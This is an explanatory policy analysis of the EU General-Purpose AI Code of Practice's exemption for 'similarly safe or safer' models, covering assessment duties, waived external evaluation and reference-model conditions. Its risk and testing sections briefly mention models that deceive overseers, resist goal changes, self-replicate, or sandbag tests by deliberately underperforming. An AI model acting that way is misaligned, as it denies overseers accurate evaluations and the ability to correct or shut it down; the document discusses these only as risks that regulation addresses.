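# Reduced assessment for "similarly safe or safer" models under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

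## The risk assessment that applies to the most capable models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers of large AI models comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a developer drop some of the Code's duties for a new model if the developer shows that the model is no riskier than an earlier one, the "safe reference model". The developer must show this separately for each kind of risk, by comparing how the two models could cause harm, how they score on quick benchmark tests and any other information it has about them. The rule is an exception to a much longer procedure, whose legal basis is Article 55 of the Act.

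### Article 55 and the Code

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Its strictest requirements for these models apply to a subset called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market, to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure.

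The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and safeguards already in place do not justify an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of this class.

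Article 55 gives little detail on method, and the Code supplies it. Independent experts drafted the Code in three chapters, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). If a provider signs, the Commission will focus on checking that it follows the Code, and may count this in its favour when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

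Signing the Code does not give a provider a legal presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised European standards. The exception for similarly safe or safer models comes from the Code, not from Article 55 of the Act, and a provider that relies on it must still comply with the Act.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. That chapter may have no practical effect for many of the 21, since it applies only to signatories that have a model in the systemic-risk class.

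Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave businesses more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act. The Commission confirmed that the AI Office, its supervisory body for general-purpose models, would still begin enforcing the rules for those models on the original date, as reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Models that were on the market before 2 August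 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. The same issue summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. A claim that a model is similarly safe or safer is one such declaration, because the developer makes the comparison itself.

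### The full assessment

A provider that has signed the Code (a "Signatory") must complete a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process before it places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out four steps.

The first is to identify the risks. The Signatory compiles a list of what could go wrong, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights, and works out which of these are systemic for the model in question. Four specified risks go on the list for every model:

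- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or makes the potential damage significantly worse.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, resists changes to its goals or replicates itself.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
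- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, particularly over long exchanges in which people do not notice the influence.

For each risk on the list the Signatory then writes systemic risk scenarios, descriptions of how the harm might come about.

In the second step, the provider analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as research literature, incident records and forecasts. It also tests the model, traces how the harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It can express the estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damages in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate". The analysis also uses information from monitoring the model after release.

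In the third step, the Signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has defined itself. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The Signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's capabilities, those capabilities improve after the assessment, or users get around the safeguards.

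If the risks are not acceptable, the fourth step is to add safety or security measures and repeat the process from the first step. The Signatory may not proceed with the release until it can judge the risks acceptable. It documents this process in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the day of release. The Code does not require the Signatory to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

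### What the tests must look like

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for the model tests in the second step, which account for much of the expense. The results must be accurate in the test setting, which requires large enough samples and test questions that have not leaked into the training data. They must also fairly reflect how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

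Signatories must also carry out elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task at the first attempt, with no tools, may succeed with a hundred attempts and a command line. Signatories must therefore be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and must test it with the tools and surrounding software they expect customers to use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. Where the case for release depends on safeguards, testers must attack those safeguards, for instance with prompts designed to defeat them or by retraining the model to ignore them.

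The people who do this work need technical skill and knowledge of the field. The Code gives a relevant doctorate or three years' experience as examples of a suitable background. Evaluators also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. They need enough time as well. The Code gives at least 20 business days, about four working weeks, as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and test methods, not as a fixed minimum. Qualified evaluators from outside the company must also test the model, unless the Signatory has searched early and found none, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

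### New models and new versions

The Code requires a full assessment for each model, so a developer needs to know what counts as a new model. Under the European Commission guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the training on a large body of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that run, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the guidelines, later development by the original provider never produces a new model. Under a separate test that applies only to other companies, a modification counts as a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

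For comparisons between models, the Code's glossary defines "model" as a single version. A developer that invokes the similarly safe or safer rule therefore compares one version of its model, with its particular tools and safeguards, to one version of the reference model. In risk assessment generally, the term covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

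Suppose a developer pre-trains a model and releases it in March. In July it releases a successor, which it has made by giving the same base model further training and access to a web browser. Whatever name the July release carries, it is the same model under the guidelines. The question under Measure 7.6 of the Code is then whether the change materially undermines the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and further training and additional tools are among the Code's own examples of changes that can. If it does, the developer must carry out the full assessment again and update the Model Report before releasing the change, though it may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. If it does not, the July release requires no update on its own account. (For its most capable models a Signatory owes the AI Office an updated report every six months anyway, with some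 exceptions.)

In December the developer releases a smaller and cheaper model from a fresh pre-training run. As a new model, it needs a full assessment and a Model Report before release by default, but the developer can compare it with an earlier model and claim the lighter treatment.

Some releases are hard to place in this scheme. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to define where a model begins and ends, and under them the small model could count either as a stage of the larger one or as a separate model. The July release is also hard to place. Because comparisons concern single versions, the developer might argue that the July version is similarly safe to the March version, and so repeat the full assessment without outside evaluators. The glossary refers to comparisons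 between different "models", in quotation marks, but does not specify whether two versions of one model qualify.

### The case for a lighter route

Article 56(2)(d) of the Act calls for risk assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risks. The third recital of the European Commission chapter applies this to the level of scrutiny and detail of documentation, and adds that Signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. This is sensible. If a developer has spent a month testing how useful a large model is to bioweapon makers and found the risk acceptable, it will probably learn little from spending a second month on a smaller model that knows less biology. The second month will also take staff and computing power away from testing stronger models.

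The difficulty is that the developer has to know that the second model is weaker before testing it to the same standard. In other, more cautious recitals in the chapter, Signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, and that precaution matters most where the scientific data do not allow a complete assessment.

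The growing number of models above the systemic-risk threshold adds to the pressure for a lighter assessment. In a statement accompanying the chapter, the independent experts who chaired its drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon no longer identify the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds of models above it within a few years. These figures are not directly comparable, since one is for providers and the other for models, but a single provider with a broad product range could well have many models above the threshold, most of them far less advanced than the leading models.

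The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, consider criteria based on capabilities, and state publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. These remedies would remove weaker models from Article 55 or, in practice, leave the duties unenforced for them. The chairs did not offer the similarly safe or safer rule as the answer. That rule keeps weaker models under the Code and reduces the work required of their providers.

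## What is reduced for a similarly safe or safer model, and what is not

A developer that establishes that a new model (the "candidate model") is similarly safe or safer can drop four duties, each of which would otherwise give someone outside the company a view of the model or its risks. These duties appear in four separate provisions of the European Commission's chapter, and their scope is worded differently, so a candidate that qualifies for one kind of risk is not automatically exempt from all four.

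### The four reductions

Before release, a developer must normally bring in independent external evaluators, who are qualified testers with no financial, operational or management dependence on it. Appendix 3.5 lifts this duty for a similarly safe or safer model. Both the duty and the "similarly safe or safer" status apply to each systemic risk separately, so a developer may be exempt from external evaluation for biological weapons but still need it for hacking. A developer that goes without external evaluation because it found no qualified evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 does not require this of a developer that relies on similarity, although Appendix 2 does require a safety margin when comparing the models.

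After release, Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that some models produce before they answer), and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and it can normally hold back their findings for no more than 30 business days. The developer does not have to give this access for a risk on which the candidate qualifies, but the exemption in Measure 3.5 covers only "the same systemic risk". The developer's other monitoring continues, and can include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, or watching public forums for signs of misuse.

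Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months. It can skip these updates for a candidate that qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk identified, but if the candidate fails to qualify for even one, the duty applies to the whole model. The waiver also removes the full assessment that Measure 1.2 requires each time a six-monthly update is due. It helps only candidates roughly level with the best models the developer sells, because six-monthly updates are not required for cheap models well below that level. The developer must still update the report after material changes.

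The fourth reduction concerns published summaries. Where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of their Model Reports and of their Framework, the document that sets out how a developer manages systemic risks across its models. A developer need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model "is a similarly safe or safer model", but Measure 10.2 does not specify for which risks. Taken literally, this might cover a model that qualifies for a single risk, so a developer could withhold a summary of its hacking tests because the model is weak in biology. That result is hard to reconcile with the chapter's ninth recital, in which Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Requiring the model to qualify for every identified risk is also difficult to justify, because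 the drafters wrote that condition into Measure 7.6 and left it out of Measure 10.2. The most workable reading is probably that the developer publishes a summary and omits the risks for which the model qualifies.

The Framework exemption applies only if all the Signatory's models are similarly safe or safer, a condition that is very hard to meet. Any chain of comparisons must end at a reference model that did not itself qualify by comparison with another model. If the Signatory built that reference model, at least one of its models does not qualify. The exemption therefore seems to suit mainly a Signatory whose reference model belongs to another developer, or perhaps one that no longer offers the reference model.

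### A model that qualifies for one risk only

Suppose a candidate model matches its reference model on general benchmarks and has no more knowledge of chemistry or biology, but extra training has made it better at finding software vulnerabilities. It meets the conditions for CBRN risk but not for cyber offence. Leaving other risks aside, its developer has the following duties.

| Duty | CBRN (qualifies) | Cyber offence (does not qualify) |
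|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and scenarios | Applies | Applies |
| Internal evaluation before release | Applies | Applies |
| External evaluation before release | Does not apply | Applies, unless an early search finds no qualified evaluator |
| Acceptance decision, mitigations and incident reporting | Apply | Apply |
| Model Report before release | Applies, with a justification of the status | Applies |
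| Free access for external evaluators after release | Does not apply | Applies |
| Other monitoring after release | Applies | Applies |
| Six-monthly Model Report update, if the model is among the developer's most capable | Applies, because the model fails for cyber offence | Applies |
| Published summary of the Model Report, where necessary | Unclear, but the developer can probably omit this risk | Applies, unless the status for one risk is enough |
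| Published summary of the Framework, where necessary | Applies, because not all the developer's models qualify | Applies, for the same reason |

The split also affects which version of the model external evaluators receive. Measure 3.5 defines the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards in relation to the risk being tested, so the developer can give its cyber evaluators a version that no longer refuses hacking requests but still refuses questions about pathogens. When a six-monthly update is due, the developer must complete the full assessment for both risks, but it need not repeat any CBRN work that is still valid.

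### What the developer must still do

The developer must still identify risks first, because it cannot compare the two models' risk scenarios until it has written them. It must also decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The candidate model needs its own decision, with its own safety margin, even if the reference model is acceptable. The developer has the same duty to put safeguards in place as it would for any other model.

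The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also unchanged. A developer has two days to make an initial report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The developer must still produce a Model Report, which must contain more if the developer claims that a model is similarly safe or safer. The report must justify how the reference model and the candidate each meet their criteria in Appendix 2. If no external evaluator took part, the developer must explain why the exemption applied. It must also supply all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A single report may cover several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without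 another, which will often be true of a candidate and its reference model.

### Whether internal testing can be lighter

No measure in the Code reduces the developer's own testing before release when a model is similarly safe or safer. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations for every identified risk and makes no exception for such models. Appendix 3.5 describes external evaluations as "in addition to internal model evaluations", and its exemption covers only the external ones.

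The doubt about internal testing comes from a passage in Appendix 2.2 on what happens when a reference model loses its standing. The developer may then have to give up the "exemptions and/or reductions" it relied on and complete the parts of the full assessment that it had skipped or reduced. External evaluation is plainly a skipped part. The reduced part is less obvious, but it could be monitoring after release, which the Code treats as part of risk analysis. The status removes external access from that monitoring and leaves the rest in place. A developer could argue that the drafters meant lighter internal testing, but the wording makes sense without it.

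A better argument for the lenient view concerns the tests used to establish the status. A developer compares the two models on light-weight benchmarks, which are quick and usually automated. If it must run the full set of internal evaluations on the candidate anyway, it will soon have much stronger evidence for the comparison, and the choice of quick tests looks odd. Those tests could still help it decide early whether to engage external evaluators, but they would be more useful under a rule that spared the developer some of its own work.

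The recitals on duplicate assessments and less advanced methods allow some flexibility for every model, not only those that are similarly safe or safer. The operative text in Measure 1.2 is narrower than the recital on duplication because it refers to earlier assessments of the same model. A developer that wants to reuse the reference model's test results for a separate candidate therefore has to rely on the recital's general principle. The only clear reduction in internal work is that a candidate that qualifies on every risk does not need the repeat assessment every six months.

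A template from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, shows how easily this point causes confusion. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. In the 13 August version, the developer "may" conduct lighter-touch evaluations of a similarly safe or safer model to confirm that it remains within established bounds. This is listed as a concession, alongside less external evaluation and simpler reporting. In the 18 November version, the same evaluations are among the things the developer "will still" do.

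The November wording is closer to the Code, because Measure 1.2 requires lighter-touch evaluations of every model at suitable points in its life, so these evaluations cannot be a concession for similarly safe or safer models. The wording is still ambiguous, however. Both versions commit the developer to full assessments for risks where the model is *not* similarly safe or safer, which suggests less than a full assessment for other risks. Yet elsewhere both versions have internal teams evaluate every model and make an exception only for external evaluators. The November version also adds a concession on publication, limited to risks for which the developer has established that the model is similarly safe or safer, which is the middle reading of Measure 10.2. The template carries no legal weight, and METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

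### How the rule changed during drafting

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had two separate rules for models that resemble earlier ones.

Measure II.4.2 of that draft, under the commitment on risk analysis, covered "safely derived models". These came directly from a "safe originator model", for instance by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), by distillation, or by quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. The originator had to have gone through the Code's risk process, be on the market and have no known material flaws. The derived model could not score higher than the originator on general benchmarks or create new risk scenarios. If these and a few other conditions held, the developer was to use its best efforts to draw on the originator's risk analysis. This expressly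 reduced internal testing, since the draft's example was using the originator's evaluation results "instead of conducting the same model evaluations again".

The developer of a safely derived model also did not need to have it externally assessed before release, or to send the AI Office an early report on whether its Framework was adequate for that model. A proposed recital would have let the developer give less detail in its Model Report.

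The other rule, in Measure II.11.1, covered models that were "similarly safe" to an existing model, or safer, whether or not they were derived from it. This class was wider, but the benefit was smaller. Developers were exempt from external assessment before release but still had to do all of their own testing.

In the final Code, the drafters merged the two rules and kept the wider class, so a candidate need not descend from its reference model. They kept the waiver of external assessment and added relief from external access after release and from publishing a summary, neither of which the European Commission's third draft had granted to similar models. They removed the clause on reusing evaluation results, which would have reduced internal evaluation. Its removal is the best evidence that they did not mean the status to have that effect.

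It is not conclusive, because the clause may have become unnecessary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's fine-tuned or compressed version of its own model generally counts as the same model, so Measure 1.2 already permits the reuse. Most of the cases that Measure II.4.2 was written for may now fall under Measure 1.2. A model from a fresh pre-training run does not fall under it, and was never a safely derived model either. Neither the third draft nor the final Code expressly permits lighter internal testing for such a model.

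In a note on Measure II.4.2, the drafters wrote that too broad a definition of similar models would "potentially open a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical feedback. They had called the measure "tightly-scoped", and it was narrow largely because it required direct descent.

The six-monthly update requirement changed between drafts. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) provided for a review of a developer's Framework at least every six months and a check, six months after each release, on whether the developer had followed it. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German Bundestag's lobby register that argues from the providers' side, objected that such reports were not based on risk and would divert safety staff into redundant documentation. The third draft replaced fixed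 six-monthly re-evaluation with updates after material changes. The final Code restored the six-month interval only for each developer's most capable models, and made similarity for every identified risk one of the grounds for exemption.

### Arguments for and against waiving external evaluation

The main argument for the waiver is that good evaluators are scarce. They need the same technical skill and knowledge of the field as a developer's own testers, and secure systems for handling what they find. For example, a developer that releases five models a year, each carrying the four specified risks, would need 20 external evaluations without the waiver, many lasting four weeks or more. If four of the models are weaker variants of the fifth and qualify on every risk, the waiver reduces the number to four, all on the model about which least is known.

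Industry made a version of this point throughout the drafting. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper in the Bundestag register, complained of provisions "inconsistent with ecosystem readiness" that would use up finite resources for risk management. The third draft's notes record repeated concerns that there were not yet enough mature evaluators, and the drafters responded by postponing the external assessment duty until November 2025. The technology trade association CCIA went further, arguing in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that mandatory third-party assessment had no place in the Code because EU legislators had already rejected it when negotiating the AI Act. *Key opportunities for improvement* described "non-restrictive" access for evaluators as far beyond current norms and preferred outside research, bug bounties and responsible disclosure.

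Civil society groups wanted more outside scrutiny. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for independent evaluation protocols and public risk assessments in its comments on the second draft. It warned in its comments on the third draft that the requirements were moving away from the spirit of the AI Act on transparency and fundamental rights. These comments concern outside scrutiny in general and do not show how much an external evaluation would add for a model that really is no riskier than its predecessor.

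The third draft answered that narrower question directly. In a proposed recital, Signatories would have recognised that external assessors can contribute expertise and independent assurance even where a model adds no risk beyond that of models already on the market. The final chapter omits the recital, but its reasoning is still sound and can be made stronger. The waiver assumes that the candidate is no riskier than the reference model, which is what an external assessor would test. The waiver is therefore most dangerous when the developer has tested poorly. If its engineers fail to bring out what the candidate can do, the candidate's scores will be too low, it will look similar to the reference model, and the external evaluators who might have noticed will be absent.

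It is unclear how often this would happen. The drafters' notes on external assessment contain no figures on how many qualified evaluators exist or how often their results differ from a developer's own. A shortage of evaluators is a reasonable ground for not requiring a month of outside work on every minor model, but a weaker one for excluding outsiders altogether, since they could spend just a few days checking the comparison itself.

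The scarcity of evaluators is a weak reason to waive access after release. Evaluators apply for that access when they have the time and interest, so offering it does not pull them away from other models. The developer must provide free use and accept the security risk of letting outsiders handle a version of the model with few safeguards. Those burdens are real, but the drafters did not cite them when they first proposed to exempt similar models from external assessment.

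### The separate exemption for models weaker than an open one

The exemption for similarly safe or safer models is easy to confuse with another in Commitment 6 of the final chapter, which also depends on comparing models. Commitment 6 requires developers to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access, but it does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is probably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. Earlier texts had no such exemption. The European Commission's second draft applied its security measures to every version and copy of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

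This exemption removes security duties but not the duties to evaluate, report and publish. To qualify, a model must be inferior to a downloadable model, whereas a similarly safe or safer model may be equal to its reference model. The downloadable model can come from any company and need not have passed a risk assessment or be acceptably safe. The exemption applies to the model as a whole, and the Code does not explain how to treat a model that is weaker than a downloadable one overall but stronger in, say, virology.

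A model can qualify for either exemption without the other. If a developer's best model is more capable than every downloadable model, a slightly smaller variant may count as similarly safe but still need full protection against theft. A new developer whose first model is less capable than a downloadable one is exempt from the security measures in Commitment 6, but without a suitable reference model, it must still complete the full assessment and look for external evaluators.

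## Which earlier model may serve as the safe reference

The reference model sets the level of risk that a candidate model must not exceed. Appendix 2.1 of the European Commission chapter gives three conditions for it:

1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
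2. The Signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A model can serve as the reference for one systemic risk but not for another. It probably has to be a systemic-risk model itself, because the chapter's glossary defines "model" that way.

### Models on sale before 10 July 2025

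A model that was on the EU market by the deadline can serve as a reference without any assessment under the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, for instance as a download, in an app or through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). A model that went on sale in the United States in May 2025 but reached the EU only in September therefore misses the deadline. However, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model sold only outside the EU counts as placed on the EU market once someone builds it into a system sold in the EU.

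The chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the systemic-risk threshold then. Any of these models that was available to Europeans by July 2025 meets the first condition.

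Developers often keep training a model after its release. The guidelines treat a June release and a further-trained version from November 2025 as one model, but comparisons under the Code are between single versions. The November version should therefore have to qualify on its own, without relying on the June release date. Otherwise it could qualify based on a date before it existed.

Article 111(3) of the AI Act gives providers of these older models until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, changed other parts of Article 111 but not this deadline, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still has the 2027 date. A provider can therefore avoid outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an old one whose own assessment is not yet due. The March 2025 draft's rule on safely derived models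 would not have allowed this.

The date rule does not expire. By August 2027 a Signatory will presumably have assessed any older model it still sells. It may never assess a model it withdraws before then, but that model could remain a reference, because Appendix 2.1 does not require a reference model to still be on sale.

The chapter does not explain why it accepts older models. One practical reason is that no reference would otherwise have existed on the day of publication. Another may be that these models had a record of public use. METR's template, for example, refers to existing models "with established safety records". But the Code sets no minimum time on the market, and a short record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Almost anyone would consider a 10% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe far too high, yet a model with that risk would still have about a 97% chance of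 getting through its first three months without one.

A better argument is that a new model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available, since anyone who wanted to misuse the new model could use the old one. This is somewhat persuasive for misuse, though less so once the old model has been withdrawn. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because each additional model in use can cause its own harm. The argument also does not depend on whether the old model was safe or came out before July 2025.

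### How far the frontier has moved since

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. It gives a rough idea of which new models could still use a reference model from before July 2025.

| Model | Release | Index score | Released before 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | Yes |
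| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), first version | March 2025 | 144.6 | Yes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), later version | June 2025 | 146.2 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | 138.6 | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | December 2025 | 150.7 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 155.1 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 174 | No |

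The last score, a record, comes from *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 and is 27 points above o3's. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is nearly two years of progress at that rate.

The older references are therefore much too weak for a new flagship model. By December 2025 they were probably also too weak for some cheaper models. Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model in Google's range, scored above both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for it is wide (146.1 to 157.9) and overlaps with o3's.

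They still matter for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train but perform about as well as models from mid-2025. These could be small models built for cheap, high-volume use, or the best models from developers well behind the leaders. If hundreds of models soon exceed the threshold, as the chairs warned, this group could be large.

A suitable score is not enough, as the case of Claude Opus 4.1 shows. Anthropic released it four weeks after the cut-off, and Epoch AI rates it well below the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which qualifies by date. But Google offers Gemini 2.5 Pro through an API and does not publish its parameters, so Anthropic would have had great difficulty meeting the visibility condition. Realistically, it could only have used its own earlier models. Epoch AI's index also measures only general capability, so a model with a low score could still be unusually good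 at virology.

### Models that have completed the full assessment

A model released after 10 July 2025 can be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The AI Office does not need to have read the report.

The timing of the Model Report can matter when a developer launches a large model and a smaller variant together. If the AI Office considers a Signatory to be acting in good faith, the Signatory may send a short interim report at release and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report covers the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the risk landscape, but leaves out most of the test results. It therefore seems unlikely to count as the Model Report under Appendix 2.1. A developer that uses the extra time for the large model will probably have to wait before using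 that model as a reference for the small one. It can avoid the wait by submitting a complete report on both models before the launch.

According to the European Commission FAQ, the AI Office would not, before August 2026, treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not fully implement the Code immediately. This leniency does not make a partial assessment count as a complete one. A model released in October 2025 after a partial assessment therefore does not meet the condition, even though a model released in June 2025 with no assessment under the Code does.

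Models from companies that have not signed the Code will rarely qualify in this way, because those companies are not required to follow the Code's assessment process or write a Model Report as the Code defines it. Models from Meta, which has not signed, are much more likely to qualify by release date.

A model that has completed the assessment need not have been released to qualify under Appendix 2.1. A developer could assess a powerful model, send the AI Office a report, keep the model for internal use and then sell a weaker one by comparison with it. But the powerful model's risks may have been acceptable only because so few people could use it. The Code lists restricted access as an example of a safety mitigation, and a developer must account for differences in mitigations when comparing two models. A public release should therefore fail the comparison if the reference was safe only because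 few people had access to it.

### Sufficient visibility

The developer must know enough about the reference model to make a meaningful comparison. The characteristics listed in Appendix 2.1 are relevant details of the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what it is given to work with, such as tools) and safety mitigations. The Code assumes that a Signatory knows enough about any model it developed itself and any model for which it has all the information needed for the full assessment, including the parameters.

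A developer is assumed to have sufficient visibility into its own models, but this is not always right. According to the guidelines, records for older models may be incomplete. Orrick notes that a provider does not have to retrain a model that was already on the market if this is not feasible, but it must disclose and justify any missing information. A developer might thus tell the AI Office that it lacks information about a 2024 model and still be assumed to have sufficient visibility into it. The safety margin in Appendix 2.2 partly makes up for this, because it must cover uncertainty from missing information about the reference model.

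The assumption is harder to satisfy with a rival's model. Suppose a company takes a rival's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and trains it so heavily that the result counts as a new model. The original is the natural reference. The company can run any test on it, inspect its architecture and retrain it to remove its safeguards, but the rival has never disclosed what data it used for training.

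Whether this matters depends on whether the training data are "necessary" for a full assessment. The Code mentions such data in several places, none of which clearly makes them indispensable:

- Measure 3.1 lists a review of training data, for instance for signs of tampering, as one of several ways to gather information.
- Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluators to relevant training data "as appropriate" for the risk and the test.
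- Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the training method and data, but only at a high level, and Measure 1.2 treats reporting as separate from the assessment.

METR's template is stricter, referring to models for which the developer has "access to weights and training details". On that reading, the company cannot rely on the assumption.

The company may still be able to use the rival's model. The Code requires sufficient visibility into the reference model and assumes it in only those two cases, so in other cases the company can try to show that it knows enough. This will be easier for some risks than for others, and the main obstacle is likely to be leaked test questions. If the benchmark questions were in the rival's training data, the reference model's score will be too high. Suppose its true level is 60%, but it scores 70% because its training data included some of the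 answers. A candidate that scores 66% without that advantage will appear weaker than the reference when it is actually stronger. The company cannot check for leaked questions directly without the training data, so it should use new or private questions or leave a wider margin.

A rival's model available only through an API is a much weaker choice. The assumption does not apply because the Signatory lacks the parameters, and it will seldom know much about the model's architecture or the safeguards behind the API. If the model came out after 10 July 2025, the Signatory must also find out whether the rival completed the full assessment and whether the AI Office received the report, neither of which has to be public. The rival could share this information under an agreement, and the chapter's fifth recital encourages developers to cooperate, but a competitor has little reason to help. In practice,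 most references will be the developer's own models, with older open-weight models as the main alternative.

### No other grounds for concern

If the reference model has completed the full assessment, there is already a reasoned judgement that its risks are acceptable, and the last condition is a check for anything else that casts doubt on that judgement. A model that qualifies by date may have no such judgement. In that case, the last condition is the only part of Appendix 2.1 that deals with the model's safety, and the developer can meet it by having no evidence of a problem.

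That is a low standard for a model that no one has tested thoroughly. A developer has grounds for concern about its 2024 model if it examined how well the model could help with a cyberattack and found something worrying, but not if it never looked. The safety margin does not fix this, because Appendix 2.2 applies it to the visibility condition and to parts of the comparison, but not to this condition. The best corrective is the rule in the ninth recital that Signatories interpret every measure by its purpose. A developer that has deliberately avoided looking for risks is not serving that purpose.

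METR's template lists post-release monitoring and serious incident reports as sources of possible concern. Other sources could include published research on how to defeat the model's safeguards or better testing methods that reveal abilities the original tests missed.

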